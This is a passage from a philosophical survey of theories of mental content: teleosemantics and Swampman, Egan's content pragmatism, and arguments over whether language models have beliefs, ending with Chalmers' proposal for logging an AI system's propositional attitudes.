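We ordinarily recognize water by its role as a colorless, odorless, tasteless liquid that we can drink, and chemists discovered that H₂O fills this role. If you were dying of thirst in an alien desert and found a liquid that filled the same role but had a different composition, XYZ, you would gladly drink it, but you wouldn't conclude that chemists were wrong about water. Papineau says the same about teleosemantics. We recognize beliefs by their role in guiding behavior, and in the actual world, states with a history of selection fill this role. Other states would fill it in a world with Swampmen, but Papineau doesn't count this as an objection.

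Papineau uses this comparison to answer an objection about brain implants. Suppose surgeons can restore a patient's lost ability to form certain beliefs with a silicon chip. Passing molecules happen to form a perfect copy of the chip, and the surgeons implant the copy by mistake. Papineau agrees that the patient would have no reason to complain, but thinks this shows only that we care about the role, just as the thirsty traveler does.

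This reply doesn't require anyone to reject premise 4. In 2001, Papineau thought that whether the word "belief" applies to an imaginary Swampman depends on how the word works in English, and that nothing important for teleosemantics depends on the answer. Someone who takes this position can accept that Swampman has beliefs and restrict premise 1 to the actual world. By 2022, Papineau had taken the stronger view that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent", because he identified representing something with having a state that selection shaped to fit behavior to that thing.

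In both papers, the reply depends on Swampman being imaginary. Papineau admits that if many Swamppeople really existed, selection history would not be what fills the belief role, and teleosemantics would be false. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, therefore restates the objection using only real organisms. Richmond mentions organisms with new traits that selection has not yet had time to act on. But such cases are easy to dispute, because a new trait may get its function from an older mechanism that selection shaped.

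The philosopher Peter Schulte pointed out another problem with the comparison to water. Being H₂O is what makes something water, because it explains the features by which we recognize water. Water also covers 71% of the earth, but that doesn't explain those features and isn't what makes it water. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain how a representation behaves now. The representation's present physical makeup explains that, and Swampman has the same makeup as the man he duplicates.

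Papineau answers that the essence of a kind has to explain why certain features keep turning up together, but doesn't have to explain how each member works. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all hunt insects in the air, and they share sharp senses, an ability to swoop and large mouths or beaks. They evolved this combination separately under similar selection pressures, so Papineau takes those pressures to be the essence of the kind. He thinks representation is a kind of this sort. Animals that use internal states to fit their behavior to distant things can usually also recognize a thing from different angles, build complex representations out of simpler ones, and adjust their responses through conditioning. These abilities evolved separately many times, and selection explains why they go together.

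Papineau's argument is about real animals, so it would hold even if everyone agreed that Swampman has thoughts. But it explains why many similar systems exist, not how any one of them sees or remembers. Papineau himself says that history may not add much to our understanding of how representation works today.

### Swampman as an experiment

Richmond agrees that Swampman fails as a counterexample, because nobody has shown that his states are examples of what scientists call representation. But Richmond thinks philosophers can still use Swampman in another kind of thought experiment, which Richmond calls an illustration. For example, a physics student might hear that explanations in quantum mechanics mention observers, and conclude that quantum effects depend on consciousness. A teacher could ask the student to imagine a universe without any conscious beings, in which a physics laboratory pops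 into existence and its machines carry out a standard experiment. The usual explanation of the result would work just as well there, so it doesn't rely on consciousness, even in our universe. The teacher doesn't have to claim that the imaginary laboratory contains a real example of observation.

Scientists reason similarly when they remove something to find out whether it matters. In an ablation study, researchers disable part of an animal's brain, or find people who have lost that part through a stroke or an injury. For example, damage to one region of the cortex can leave people unable to recognize objects that they can still reach for and grasp. Researchers infer that healthy people don't use this region for grasping. This inference can't be dismissed just because a damaged brain is not an example of a healthy one.

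Researchers can also remove features of an animal's surroundings. A frog will starve among dead insects, but it will leap at a dangled piece of meat or almost any other small thing that moves like an insect. So when frogs catch real insects, they probably rely on size and movement and ignore most other features. Later experiments on toads used cardboard cutouts, and nobody dismisses the results on the grounds that cardboard isn't prey.

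In Richmond's argument, Swampman is Davidson with the history of selection removed:

1. Scientists could explain Swampman's abilities in terms of representations just as successfully as they explain Davidson's, and in the same ways.
2. So the success of these explanations does not depend on a history of selection.
3. We should define a scientific kind by the features it needs to do its work in explanations.
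4. Therefore we should not define representation by a history of selection.

Premise 3 comes from the teleosemanticists themselves. None of the premises says that Swampman has representations.

To support premise 1, Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling either team which man it has. Both teams give out questionnaires, measure reaction times, scan brains and build computer models. Richmond sees no reason why the models of Swampman should predict behavior less well than the models of Davidson, reveal less about the brain or be less useful to doctors. A team that wanted to know how Swampman's brain evolved would reach false conclusions, but the argument covers only explanations of how someone manages to remember, navigate or tell things apart. It also excludes abilities that involve history by definition. For example, Swampman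 can't recognize his own mother because he doesn't have one, but psychologists who measure the accuracy of someone's memory aren't measuring that kind of ability.

Ablation studies can mislead, and Richmond considers whether this one does. After an injury, another part of the brain may take over the work of the missing part, so a patient's good performance doesn't prove that the missing part did nothing before. It seems unlikely that the team with Swampman is similarly making up for his missing history, perhaps with extra data or assumptions, because the team doesn't know that anything is missing. An experimenter who removes one thing may also add another by accident. In one study, people still judged depth well without the cues that come from having two eyes, but only because the test images contained other, unintended cues. Richmond can't find anything comparable that Swampman gains by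 losing his history.

Some teleosemanticists reply that Swampman soon acquires a history of selection, because he starts to learn on his first morning. Richmond answers that psychologists could study him before then. And if a few minutes of learning were enough, it would be hard to see why these philosophers also include evolution in their theories. Other teleosemanticists say that psychologists want generalizations about whole species, and that these depend on common history. Richmond replies that psychologists also build models and solve particular problems, and that kinds without a historical definition might support generalizations equally well. A good experiment changes only the feature it is meant to test, so it need not be a trick that the explanations fit Swampman only because philosophers made him so similar to Davidson.

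Another example of Davidson's suggests a better objection. Two patches of skin can be in exactly the same condition, but only a patch whose condition was caused by the sun is sunburned. Two doctors who did not know which patch was sunburned could treat both equally well, so explanations of how the skin hurts and heals do not depend on the sun. But we also use the concept of sunburn to explain why people who stayed in the shade are fine, and that explanation does depend on the sun. By the same reasoning, whether history belongs in the definition of representation depends on what we want to explain. Richmond seems to be right that history adds nothing to an explanation of how one man's brain lets him find his way home. But we need selection, as Papineau says, to explain why so many unrelated animals have similar systems for finding their way.

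The laboratories might also be wrong about Swampman without noticing. In an example adapted from Ryder, Davidson looks at an elm and takes it for a beech. On Ryder's theory, the brain forms internal models of things by copying their structure, and the state Davidson applies to the elm is about beeches because beeches were its template. Swampman has the same state, but no tree was its template. If the state fits elms and beeches equally well, nothing makes it about beeches, so Swampman has not made a mistake. Yet both teams would report that their subject mistook an elm for a beech.

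If Ryder is right, the report on Swampman is false, even though it predicts Swampman's next actions as well as the report on Davidson predicts Davidson's. Ryder would still let us talk as if Swampman had made a mistake, because Swampman's states match much of the world, if only by luck. Ryder calls this "pragmatic" content, and compares it to using a rock that happens to be shaped like Davidson's house to work out where the rooms are. Premise 1 is therefore safe if an explanation only has to predict behavior and guide treatment. If the explanation must also be right about who made a mistake, Richmond needs a theory of error that doesn't depend on history, and the disjunction problem shows how hard it is to find one.

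### Optimized by history or by structure

People who work on AI have had the same dispute. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski defends a version of teleosemantics that isn't limited to biology, in which a thing means whatever it has been optimized to reflect. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights in training, optimizes a language model. People optimized that algorithm, and evolution optimized people.

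Demski had claimed that this theory could give meaning to Swampman's thoughts. A reader, James Diacoumis, objected that nothing had ever optimized them. In reply, Demski distinguished two senses of "optimized". Something is historically optimized if an optimizer shaped it in the past. It is structurally optimized if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves some purpose, wherever it came from. Swampman is structurally optimized because we can predict a lot about him by assuming that his thoughts fit his surroundings.

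Each sense has a drawback. Gas atoms constantly move into new arrangements, and the universe contains so much gas that some of it will at some moment spell "1+1=2". This pattern and Swampman's first thoughts both lack meaning if meaning depends on history, and both have it if meaning depends on structure. Assuming that gas has a purpose is a terrible way to predict its behavior in general, but Demski suspects that this doesn't exclude the pattern, because we should be able to consider one patch of gas at one moment, for which the assumption predicts very well.

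Demski concludes that we can define meaning by structure or by history, depending on whether we want such accidents to have it. Like Andow, Demski treats the verdicts as a guide to which concept people want.

Diacoumis wants to say that Swampman has thoughts and the gas does not. In a frog, one mechanism produces a state when a fly appears, and another uses this state to aim the tongue. Swampman's brain has mechanisms that produce and use states in this way, but the gas has none. Diacoumis therefore thinks that content consists in these causal roles, and that optimization is how systems normally acquire it. Diacoumis admits one difficulty, that several mechanisms might count as the user of a state. A history of selection would help to determine which one the state is for.

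Another commenter argued that these cases do involve optimization. Most English-speaking people formed at random would report nonsensical memories, and most random textbooks would be full of false statements, so Swampman makes sense because the inventor of the story picked one who does. This is a good reason not to trust a textbook you know is random. But it doesn't explain how Swampman's thoughts could have content, because the inventor's choice of which accident to describe has no effect on the accident.

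Someone who prefers the historical definition may have to deny that Swampman has thoughts only at first. As Demski points out, Swampman's brain would begin to improve the fit between his thoughts and his surroundings as soon as he looked around, whereas the gas would scatter immediately. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, also holds that Swampman's states can acquire content, while still maintaining that content depends on causal history.

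### A language model that arises by chance

An invented example illustrates what these views imply about language models. Suppose a company has trained a model with a billion weights and stores each weight as 16 bits. A fault then fills another computer's memory with random bits that happen to match the stored weights exactly. The odds against this are 2 to the power of 16 billion to one, a number with about 4.8 billion digits. The company's usual software can run either set of weights, producing the "trained model" from the first and the "chance model" from the second.

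Researchers who studied only the finished models would not notice any difference between them. If the software is the same, a model's activations depend only on its weights w and the input x. We can write them as f(w, x). Since the weights are equal,

f(w_trained, x) = f(w_chance, x)

for every input x. A probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some feature off a network's activations, would be equally accurate on both models. If researchers changed an activation to see how the output changed, they would get the same result twice. Only the models' pasts could give them away. The company might have saved copies of the trained model at various stages of training, but the chance model has no earlier stages.

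If Millikan's account of Swampman carries over, the chance model belongs to the same real kind as the trained model because their structures are identical, but not to any kind whose members are alike because of their training. Its states would have no functions, so they would be neither correct nor incorrect. Under Papineau's 2022 definition, natural selection shapes representational systems to help animals fit their behavior to their circumstances. This also excludes the chance model, and it might exclude the trained one. But Papineau allows that learning can create functions, and that a mechanism with a function can pass on functions to new things it produces. A teleosemanticist could use either idea to argue that training gives functions to a language model's states.

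On Papineau's earlier view, the chance model is irrelevant because it is imaginary. If the company replaced the trained model with it, customers, like the patient with the accidental implant, would have nothing to complain about. But this would not show what, if anything, fills the role of belief in models that actually exist.

For Diacoumis, and for anyone who adopts Demski's structural definition, any content in the trained model's states is also in the chance model's states. On the historical definition, only the trained model's states have content at first. Whether the chance model's states could soon acquire it is less clear than in Swampman's case, because the model's weights do not change as it reads and answers messages. Its activations do change, and a defender of the historical definition would have to decide whether that counts as optimization. The company could also test the chance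 model and keep it because it answers well. That would be a kind of selection, like natural selection preserving a useful mutation that arose by chance. The model's states might then acquire functions without any change to its weights.

Richmond's argument applies easily to this case. If one team studied the trained model and another the chance model, they would explain the models' abilities equally well. So if explanations in terms of representations succeed for the trained model, their success doesn't depend on the model having been trained. But the argument gives no reason to think that such explanations do succeed. Someone who doubts that language models represent anything could say that both teams would do better to describe the activations without mentioning content.

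Real language models all have a training history, but the example still matters for research on them. Studies of a finished model's activations would give the same results for the chance model. If history helps determine content, such studies can't establish what a state is about unless researchers also know how the developers trained the model. If history doesn't matter to content, researchers can leave it out of their definition of representation, though it may still give them useful clues. Papineau imagines someone using an old bicycle as a spinning wheel. If you knew only that it was useful for spinning, you could make sense of its odd features by learning that someone had designed it as a bicycle.

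### A third use for thought experiments

Philosophers who use Swampman as a counterexample need the verdict that he has thoughts. On the constraint reading, this verdict refutes teleosemantics, and on the evidence reading it counts against the theory to some degree. Richmond's argument depends instead on a prediction about how well certain explanations would work if someone took away Swampman's history. Richmond compares this to asking what your mother would do if she found out you had been in a fight. You can answer because you know your mother, and we can make predictions about the two laboratories because we know roughly how neuroscientists work. The prediction may be wrong, but people who disagree about whether Swampman thinks can still agree on it.

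We can use the coincidental map of London in the same way. A visitor could follow it to Trafalgar Square as well as they could follow a cartographer's map. But ten correct streets are good evidence about the next one only if a cartographer drew the map, because most random patterns that match ten streets would get the next one wrong. We can see this without deciding whether the map represents London.

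## The view that a system's behaviour is where the inquiry starts

Hundreds of millions of people have talked to a chatbot, and they say that it understood their question, told them something about Paris or made a joke. If verdicts on imagined cases such as Swampman are evidence about what has content, these everyday judgments about real systems should be evidence too. Some philosophers think the everyday judgments are better evidence than any theory of content.

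Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a strong version of this view in *Going Whole Hog*. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans, though they set aside whether it is conscious.

### From answers to beliefs

The argument begins with ordinary observations. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. If it names the wrong author for a book and you correct it, it admits the mistake. The argument then adds assumptions that link one mental capacity to another:

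1. ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them.
2. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
3. Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about that topic.
4. Anything that knows something also believes it.
5. To answer a question is to act, and anything that acts has intentions and goals.
6. Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.
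7. Therefore ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and it can reason.

Cappelen and Dever think only that each step is reasonable unless there is evidence against it, not that these links hold by definition. Teachers give exams because correct answers are a sign of knowledge. Someone who agrees that a chatbot correctly answered a question about Madrid but denies that it knew the answer would need a reason to treat it differently from a student. They would also have trouble explaining why the chatbot keeps getting such questions right.

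Many philosophers would work in the opposite order, first deciding what understanding is and then checking whether a language model has it. Cappelen and Dever call this "the Reverse" and think it is almost always a mistake. Biologists could find frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask Mandarin speakers to talk to her, and don't wait for linguists to agree on the grammar. Seeing a robot walk is enough to show that walking doesn't require muscles. Similarly, if ChatGPT understands questions, then understanding doesn't require a body or an evolutionary past.

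They treat functions in the same way. They think ChatGPT aims at the truth, although it did not evolve and its designers did not choose its weights. So they look for another possible explanation for this aim, and suggest training, which keeps weights that score well and changes those that don't. A defender of teleosemantics might also say that training gives a model's states functions, but would use this to argue that the states have content. The two approaches disagree about the chance model, the imagined copy of a trained model that arises when random bits fill a computer's memory. It would answer questions just as well as the original, so an observer would have the same evidence that it understands them. Someone who thinks content depends on history would have to say that this evidence is misleading.

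### How well people recognize minds

Cappelen and Dever defend the first premise against doubters by arguing that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds. A great many people have interacted with language models and judged that the models say and believe things. Cappelen and Dever conclude that there is a lot of strong evidence that the models do, and that we should accept this unless we find evidence against it.

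They put our accuracy at "well over 99%", because we almost never think that a refrigerator has beliefs or that the person next to us has none. An obvious counterexample is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules. They answer that it fooled people only briefly, if at all. In one transcript, a company vice president who did not know he was typing to ELIZA lost patience after four of its sentences and asked to talk in person. But this is a poor example of someone seeing through a machine, since he presumably asked because he still believed there was someone to talk to.

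They have a better reply to the suggestion that users don't mean what they say. If you complain that your refrigerator is angry with you and someone asks whether refrigerators can get angry, you take it back. But if you say that ChatGPT told you how to get from Heathrow to central London and someone asks whether it can really tell you things, you will probably say yes and describe the directions, which suggests that you meant it literally.

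The figure of 99% is harder to defend for new kinds of systems. We might be right so often because we recognize people, and people have minds. In that case our record is weak evidence that we would be right about things that talk like people but aren't people. Cappelen and Dever reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. But an author can decide that a creature has a mind, so these attributions don't test whether we would be right about a real one.

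They also argue that billions of conversations with actual systems far outweigh what a few theorists think about the octopus test or the Chinese Room, in which an imagined man answers questions in Chinese by following rules. The number of conversations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If fluent language makes people attribute understanding whether or not it is there, then a billion such judgments all reflect the same inclination. But unlike a short story about an octopus, the conversations are long and varied, which gives users many chances to notice that something is wrong.

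### "Just an X"

Skeptics often say that a language model is just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever use the name "Just an X" fallacy for showing that a model is X and concluding, without further argument, that it is nothing more. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just that. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, and it is also worth a hundred dollars.

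A more careful skeptic adds the premise that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever ask whether "everything" includes understanding questions. If it does, the skeptic has admitted that the model understands them. If it doesn't, the skeptic has assumed the conclusion.

This dilemma leaves out an option. The skeptic could describe the model's behaviour neutrally, as producing certain words after certain others, and claim that prediction explains all of it. The words would then no longer be evidence of understanding, since we could explain them without it. This argument is not a fallacy, but the skeptic has to show that the explanation is good enough.

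### Blockhead

Ned Block's lookup machine, known as Blockhead, is a natural test for any argument from behavior. Its table has to contain every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Block intended it as a counterexample to the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is as good as a person's.

On the constraint reading, the verdict that Blockhead is not intelligent limits what can count as a mind, because any acceptable concept of intelligence must then take into account how a system produces its replies. This refutes the view that having a mind consists in behaving in the right way. Cappelen and Dever hold instead that behavior is evidence of a mind, and evidence can mislead. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent person could be in the same position. So they can accept that Blockhead is not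 intelligent. If we judged instead that Blockhead is intelligent, the case would give us no reason to distrust behavior.

They add that the mere possibility of such a case shouldn't even reduce our confidence. That seems right for Blockhead itself, because nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. Even if only one in 10^100 made sense, the table would need about 10^370 entries, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. But there may be ways to hold a conversation without understanding it that need far less storage, and our confidence should depend on how likely we are to meet a system that uses one.

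Millière and Buckner deny that language models are literally Blockheads, since the models do more than repeat stored text. They take more seriously the suggestion that a model interpolates, handling new tasks only when they are similar enough to its training examples. Skeptics point out that small changes to a problem have sometimes ruined a model's performance.

In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the father's son, saying "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) report in *Deflating Deflationism* that language models kept giving this answer even to a version in which the mother had died in the crash. But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although Noah built the ark. Grzankowski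 and colleagues conclude that such mistakes don't by themselves show that a system can't reason.

Millière and Buckner recommend carefully controlled tests with new problems, and studies of internal mechanisms, to find out whether a model has learned only shallow patterns. They therefore treat Blockhead as a reason to look beyond ordinary conversation, whatever the right concept of a mind is.

The usual verdict on Blockhead also concerns intelligence rather than content. Blockhead's replies are English sentences that people stored in it, so they might have derived content, like the sentences in a phrasebook, even if the machine understands nothing.

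### The debunking objection

If we learned that Jones was an actor shooting a murder scene, we would reconsider the knife as evidence. Skeptics say we know something similar about language models. Developers train them to continue text written by people, who have thoughts and write about them, so a model would sound as if it had thoughts whether or not it had any.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a model conversing as well as it does is 0.95 if its states have content and 0.9 if they have none. Someone who began with even odds would then raise the probability of content only from 0.5 to about 0.51 after observing its conversation. The dispute is about whether the second probability is that high.

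Grzankowski and colleagues examine an argument that mental states are superfluous because training already explains what a model does. They think this argument works only if the explanation from training competes with the explanation from mental states, so that we can't accept both, and is the better of the two.

They doubt that the explanations usually compete. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing their neurons or by saying they were thirsty, and most people accept both. Training a model to predict text also trains it on many different tasks. To predict what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to complete a logical argument, and it might learn some logic to do so.

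The explanation from training isn't clearly better either. It is simpler, because it mentions no mental states, but it would fit almost anything a model might say. In one test, Sally hides an object, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the model has to say where Sally will look. If a model answers correctly because it can keep track of what other people believe, we should expect it to pass different tests of the same ability. Knowing that developers trained it to predict text doesn't tell us whether it will.

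Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of conscious experience. The training data contain many descriptions of pain and joy, which plausibly explains why a model produces similar ones even if it feels nothing. This suggests that the debunking objection is strongest where imitation is enough to produce the behaviour, and weaker where a model solves a problem unlike any in its training data, because there is no answer to copy. But success on a new problem shows only that the model has some general ability. A skeptic can say that the model learned a procedure that works for such problems, and predict the same successes without mentioning content.

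Other debunkers argue that a model's history rules out understanding, for example because the model learned from text alone and never shared thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models may well learn to represent what people want when developers fine-tune them on human preferences. They add that nobody has established what kinds of history a system needs in order to understand. Someone who accepts Davidson's verdict on Swampman has a reason to think some history is necessary, but would still have to show that training is the wrong kind.

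Grzankowski and colleagues' own position, "modest inflationism", is more cautious than the Whole Hog Thesis. They treat everyday descriptions of chatbots as fallible evidence about what concepts such as belief apply to. A scientific theory can overrule these descriptions, but it should explain why people got them wrong. Botanists decided that kelp is not a plant, for instance, but they still relied on the ordinary concept to choose the scientific category that best matched the word "plant". Grzankowski and colleagues would apply this approach to belief and desire, but are much more cautious about consciousness, which may require far more of a system.

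They use an account from Jerry Fodor to illustrate how little belief might require. On this account, believing something means having an internal state that has the right content and plays the right part in causing behavior. If this is right, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France only if one of its states has that content. Conversations with the model may be evidence that it has such a state, but we still need a theory to explain what gives the state its content.

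### What a capacity can show

Cappelen and Dever give the example of asking how many results are possible when four people race and exactly two of them tie. There are 6 ways to choose the pair who tie, and 6 ways to order the pair and the other two runners, so the answer is 36. The chatbot Claude answers correctly, and Cappelen and Dever take this as evidence that it reasoned its way to the answer.

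Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain in *How LLMs Might Think* why this kind of inference is risky. When you see a tree, your visual system has to use ambiguous patterns of light to infer how far away the tree is. Seeing involves inference, but you don't infer anything yourself. Similarly, a language model might have an ability that involves inference even though only a part of it makes the inferences. This possibility threatens the sixth step of the argument for the Whole Hog Thesis.

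They propose asking instead what it takes to change how a system moves from one thought to another. Suppose you once ate some fish that someone had poisoned, and the smell of that fish still makes you feel sick. Knowing about the poison doesn't help, because the smell and the sickness are merely associated in your mind. You can weaken an association by repeatedly experiencing one thing without the other (extinction) or by pairing it with a new reward or punishment (counterconditioning). An inference, by contrast, can change when someone gives you a good reason.

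Gottlieb and colleagues argue that training works in these associative ways. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously", but it will stop after further training on all of Wikipedia, which looks like extinction. Low ratings from people during fine-tuning look like counterconditioning. Telling a model something in conversation looks more like giving it a reason, but it doesn't change the model's weights. They think a model would have to store its beliefs in its weights, and that it can't act on a reason it doesn't believe. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate.

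The step about conversation is the weakest. They admit that a model given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7 can work out that 4 goes with 9, and that this doesn't look much like association. They also count momentary judgments as thoughts, not just lasting beliefs. A momentary judgment could consist in a model's activations, which change throughout a conversation, so a model might respond to a reason while its weights stay the same.

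Even if they are right, a model's states could still be about the world. They grant this aboutness for the sake of argument, and ask only how a model gets from one state to the next. A creature that merely associates Paris with France still has to represent Paris and France.

### Contents that people may lack

Cappelen and Dever also suggest that AI systems may represent things for which people have no concepts. If people in a town started to die younger and nobody knew why, researchers might give an AI system medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else. The system might find a factor that links certain hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high air pressure. That factor might be a disease without a name, or it might not fit any category that people use.

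Cappelen and Dever mention a possible sign of non-human content from a study in which researchers used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The best description GPT-4 found for one neuron was truth, skin or sun. That neuron might respond to an odd mixture of familiar things, or to one thing we have no word for. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that it has non-human content. The disjunction problem shows that a list of what activates a neuron wouldn't settle what it represents, or whether it represents anything.

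We could try to understand such a system by finding the closest human content, much as a written description captures part of what a painting shows. We could also invent a word, such as "gloobish", for whatever feature the system detects when its red light flashes. This would let us talk about the feature without understanding it, just as you could invent a word for the meaning of a Greek sentence without knowing any Greek.

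These possibilities make it harder to rely on ordinary observation. Cappelen and Dever accept that a system might use our words to express contents of its own, so that "Lucie is high risk" need not mean that Lucie is high risk. They think we can usually ignore this, because most answers are plainly answers to our questions. But users could be right that a system means something and still be wrong about what it means, so users' judgments are better evidence that a system represents something than of what it represents.

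### Which descriptions are allowed at the start

Suppose someone asks a model a question and it prints "Paris is the capital of France". We can say that it produced those words, that the user took them as an answer, or that it told the user that Paris is the capital. Only the last describes the model itself as doing something with content, and the argument for the Whole Hog Thesis starts from that description.

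Cappelen and Dever discuss whether starting from a system's behaviour begs the question. They admit that you can't persuade someone who doubts that the Loch Ness monster exists by citing sightings, since that person also doubts that anyone has seen it. You would have to cite reports of sightings. They still think it fair to begin with reactions that nearly everyone has. A skeptic can accept that people have these reactions, but the argument then depends on how reliable the reactions are for this new kind of system, which is part of what the skeptic doubts. However, a skeptic who accepts only descriptions of printed words as evidence is applying a standard that nobody applies to a stranger who gives them directions.

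Skeptics also describe outputs in terms of content. Someone who cites a chatbot's false statements as evidence that it understands nothing is treating those outputs as meaningful, because a meaningless string of letters can't be false. The skeptic can reply that the words have only derived content, as a false sentence in a guidebook does. If so, both sides can call a model's words true or false before they agree on whether anything inside the model represents the world.

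## The view that content is the interpreter's description

Egan thinks there is often no fact about what a neuron or a pattern of activation represents, although researchers who ask the question usually assume there is. She also thinks cognitive science doesn't need such facts. In her view, researchers discover which states a system has, how these states affect one another and what they respond to. They then describe the states as being about something to make their discoveries easier to follow.

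For example, the vision scientist David Marr proposed that an early stage of vision measures the intensity of light across the retina, smooths out the noise and calculates how sharply the intensity changes. Sharp changes often occur at the edges of objects, so the calculation helps an animal see where things are. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan points out that the same mechanism could do the same mathematics in a system for hearing, where its results would not correspond to edges. Her "theory proper" covers the mathematics, the physical states that carry it out, and the facts about the surroundings that make it useful. She calls the statement that one of these states "represents an edge" only a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory with the ability Marr wanted to explain, the ability to see.

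Theorists can't choose just any gloss. Egan notes that we could describe a system's states as representing stock prices only if the states followed the market. But she thinks such facts always leave several descriptions open.

### Three contents for one frog

In a frog's normal surroundings, the state that triggers its tongue correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things, because most small dark moving things there are flies and flies are food. In a comment on *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan matches each of these contents to something a theorist might want to explain. Two invented cases, a pellet that someone rolls past the frog and a fly that the frog can't digest, show how much depends on the choice:

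| Content | What the theorist wants to explain | The pellet | The indigestible fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | The frog's role in its environment | Mistake | Correct |
| Frog food | How the process helps the frog survive | Mistake | Mistake |
| Small dark moving thing | How the prey-catching mechanism works | Correct | Correct |

Egan's argument from the frog goes roughly as follows:

1. If the state really has a content, there is a definite answer to the question of when it is correct.
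2. The three candidates give different answers.
3. The state correlates with all three things, and the frog benefits from all three correlations.
4. So only a theorist's interests favor one candidate over the others.
5. A theorist's interests can't determine what is really going on inside a frog.
6. Therefore the state has no content of its own, apart from what theorists assign to it.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea rejects the fourth step. He begins with outcomes that a system produces reliably because evolution, learning or something similar has preserved its tendency to produce them. He holds that a state represents whatever condition directly explains how the system achieved such an outcome. We can explain the frog's survival by saying that its state correlates with small black things, but only if we add that small black things near frogs are usually nutritious.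 A correlation with nutritious flying objects explains the frog's survival without that addition, so Shea concludes that the state represents nutritious flying objects.

In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) answers that the second explanation is simpler only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. She thinks Shea relies on our preference for transparent explanations. Shea had tried to preempt this objection by saying that scientific explanations describe objective relations of dependence. Egan agrees that the relations are objective, but says there are too many of them. Flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the state to fire, and nothing in the world makes one of these relations more direct than the others.

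In his reply, Shea says that causes determine content and that transparency is only a side effect. Heavier objects are often bigger, but an object tips a scale because of its mass, not its size. Similarly, the frog survived because it swallowed a fly, and the fly's color did nothing to keep it alive. Shea admits that this may not settle whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object", but he thinks it rules out "small black thing".

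This answers the charge about transparency well, but it leaves out the fly's color. If the state responds only to dark things, the frog would have ignored a white fly, so the color was one of the causes of the meal. Shea's test excludes it because he asks why the snap succeeded, not what triggered it. Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, paid more attention to what triggers the similar response in toads, and concluded that the toad's state represents a moving wormlike stimulus. Both think content is real, and they disagree partly because they want it to explain different things, as Egan would expect. Shea could reply that an interest in weight explains why people build scales, but doesn't determine how much anything weighs. That reply works only if the job of content is to explain success.

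Other critics doubt that researchers can describe what is inside a system before they assign content to it. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether Egan can treat the vehicles as real and their contents as a gloss. They argue that neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for activity that correlates with what they take to be its content. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, accepts that neuroscientists look for such correlations, but says that a correlation between a cell and a stimulus is an objective fact that helps determine a content, not a content itself. A visual scientist may start by guessing that a cell represents edges, find out exactly what it responds to, and revise the description.

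### Interpretationism and thought logs

Egan's view differs from interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it best explains its behavior. Interpretationists can say that a chess program really wants to win if the best interpretation of its play includes that goal, without having to find a separate state inside the program for each goal. Egan starts from internal states, which operate whether or not anyone interprets them, and denies that even a very useful description gives them content of their own.

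Interpretationists disagree about what an interpreter may take into account. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Davidson, who allowed only facts about behavior, with the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and have to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Chalmers proposes a similar project for AI systems. The interpreter would use a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings, to work out its propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as belief and desire, toward something that can be true or false.

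Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would list these attitudes as they occur. A log might record that a chess program has the goal of winning, that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, and that it therefore has the goal of making that move.

Such a log would have to contain more than a list of active concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if the log recorded complete propositions, it would also have to distinguish beliefs from goals, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has the goal of starting a war.

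The interpreter would also need rules for getting from computational facts to contents. Chalmers finds two kinds of rule in most theories. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under suitable conditions, such as those of training. According to use principles, a state's content depends on the processing and behavior it leads to. He reports that most philosophers expect neither kind to be enough alone. Correlation seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and a state's use is often compatible with several contents.

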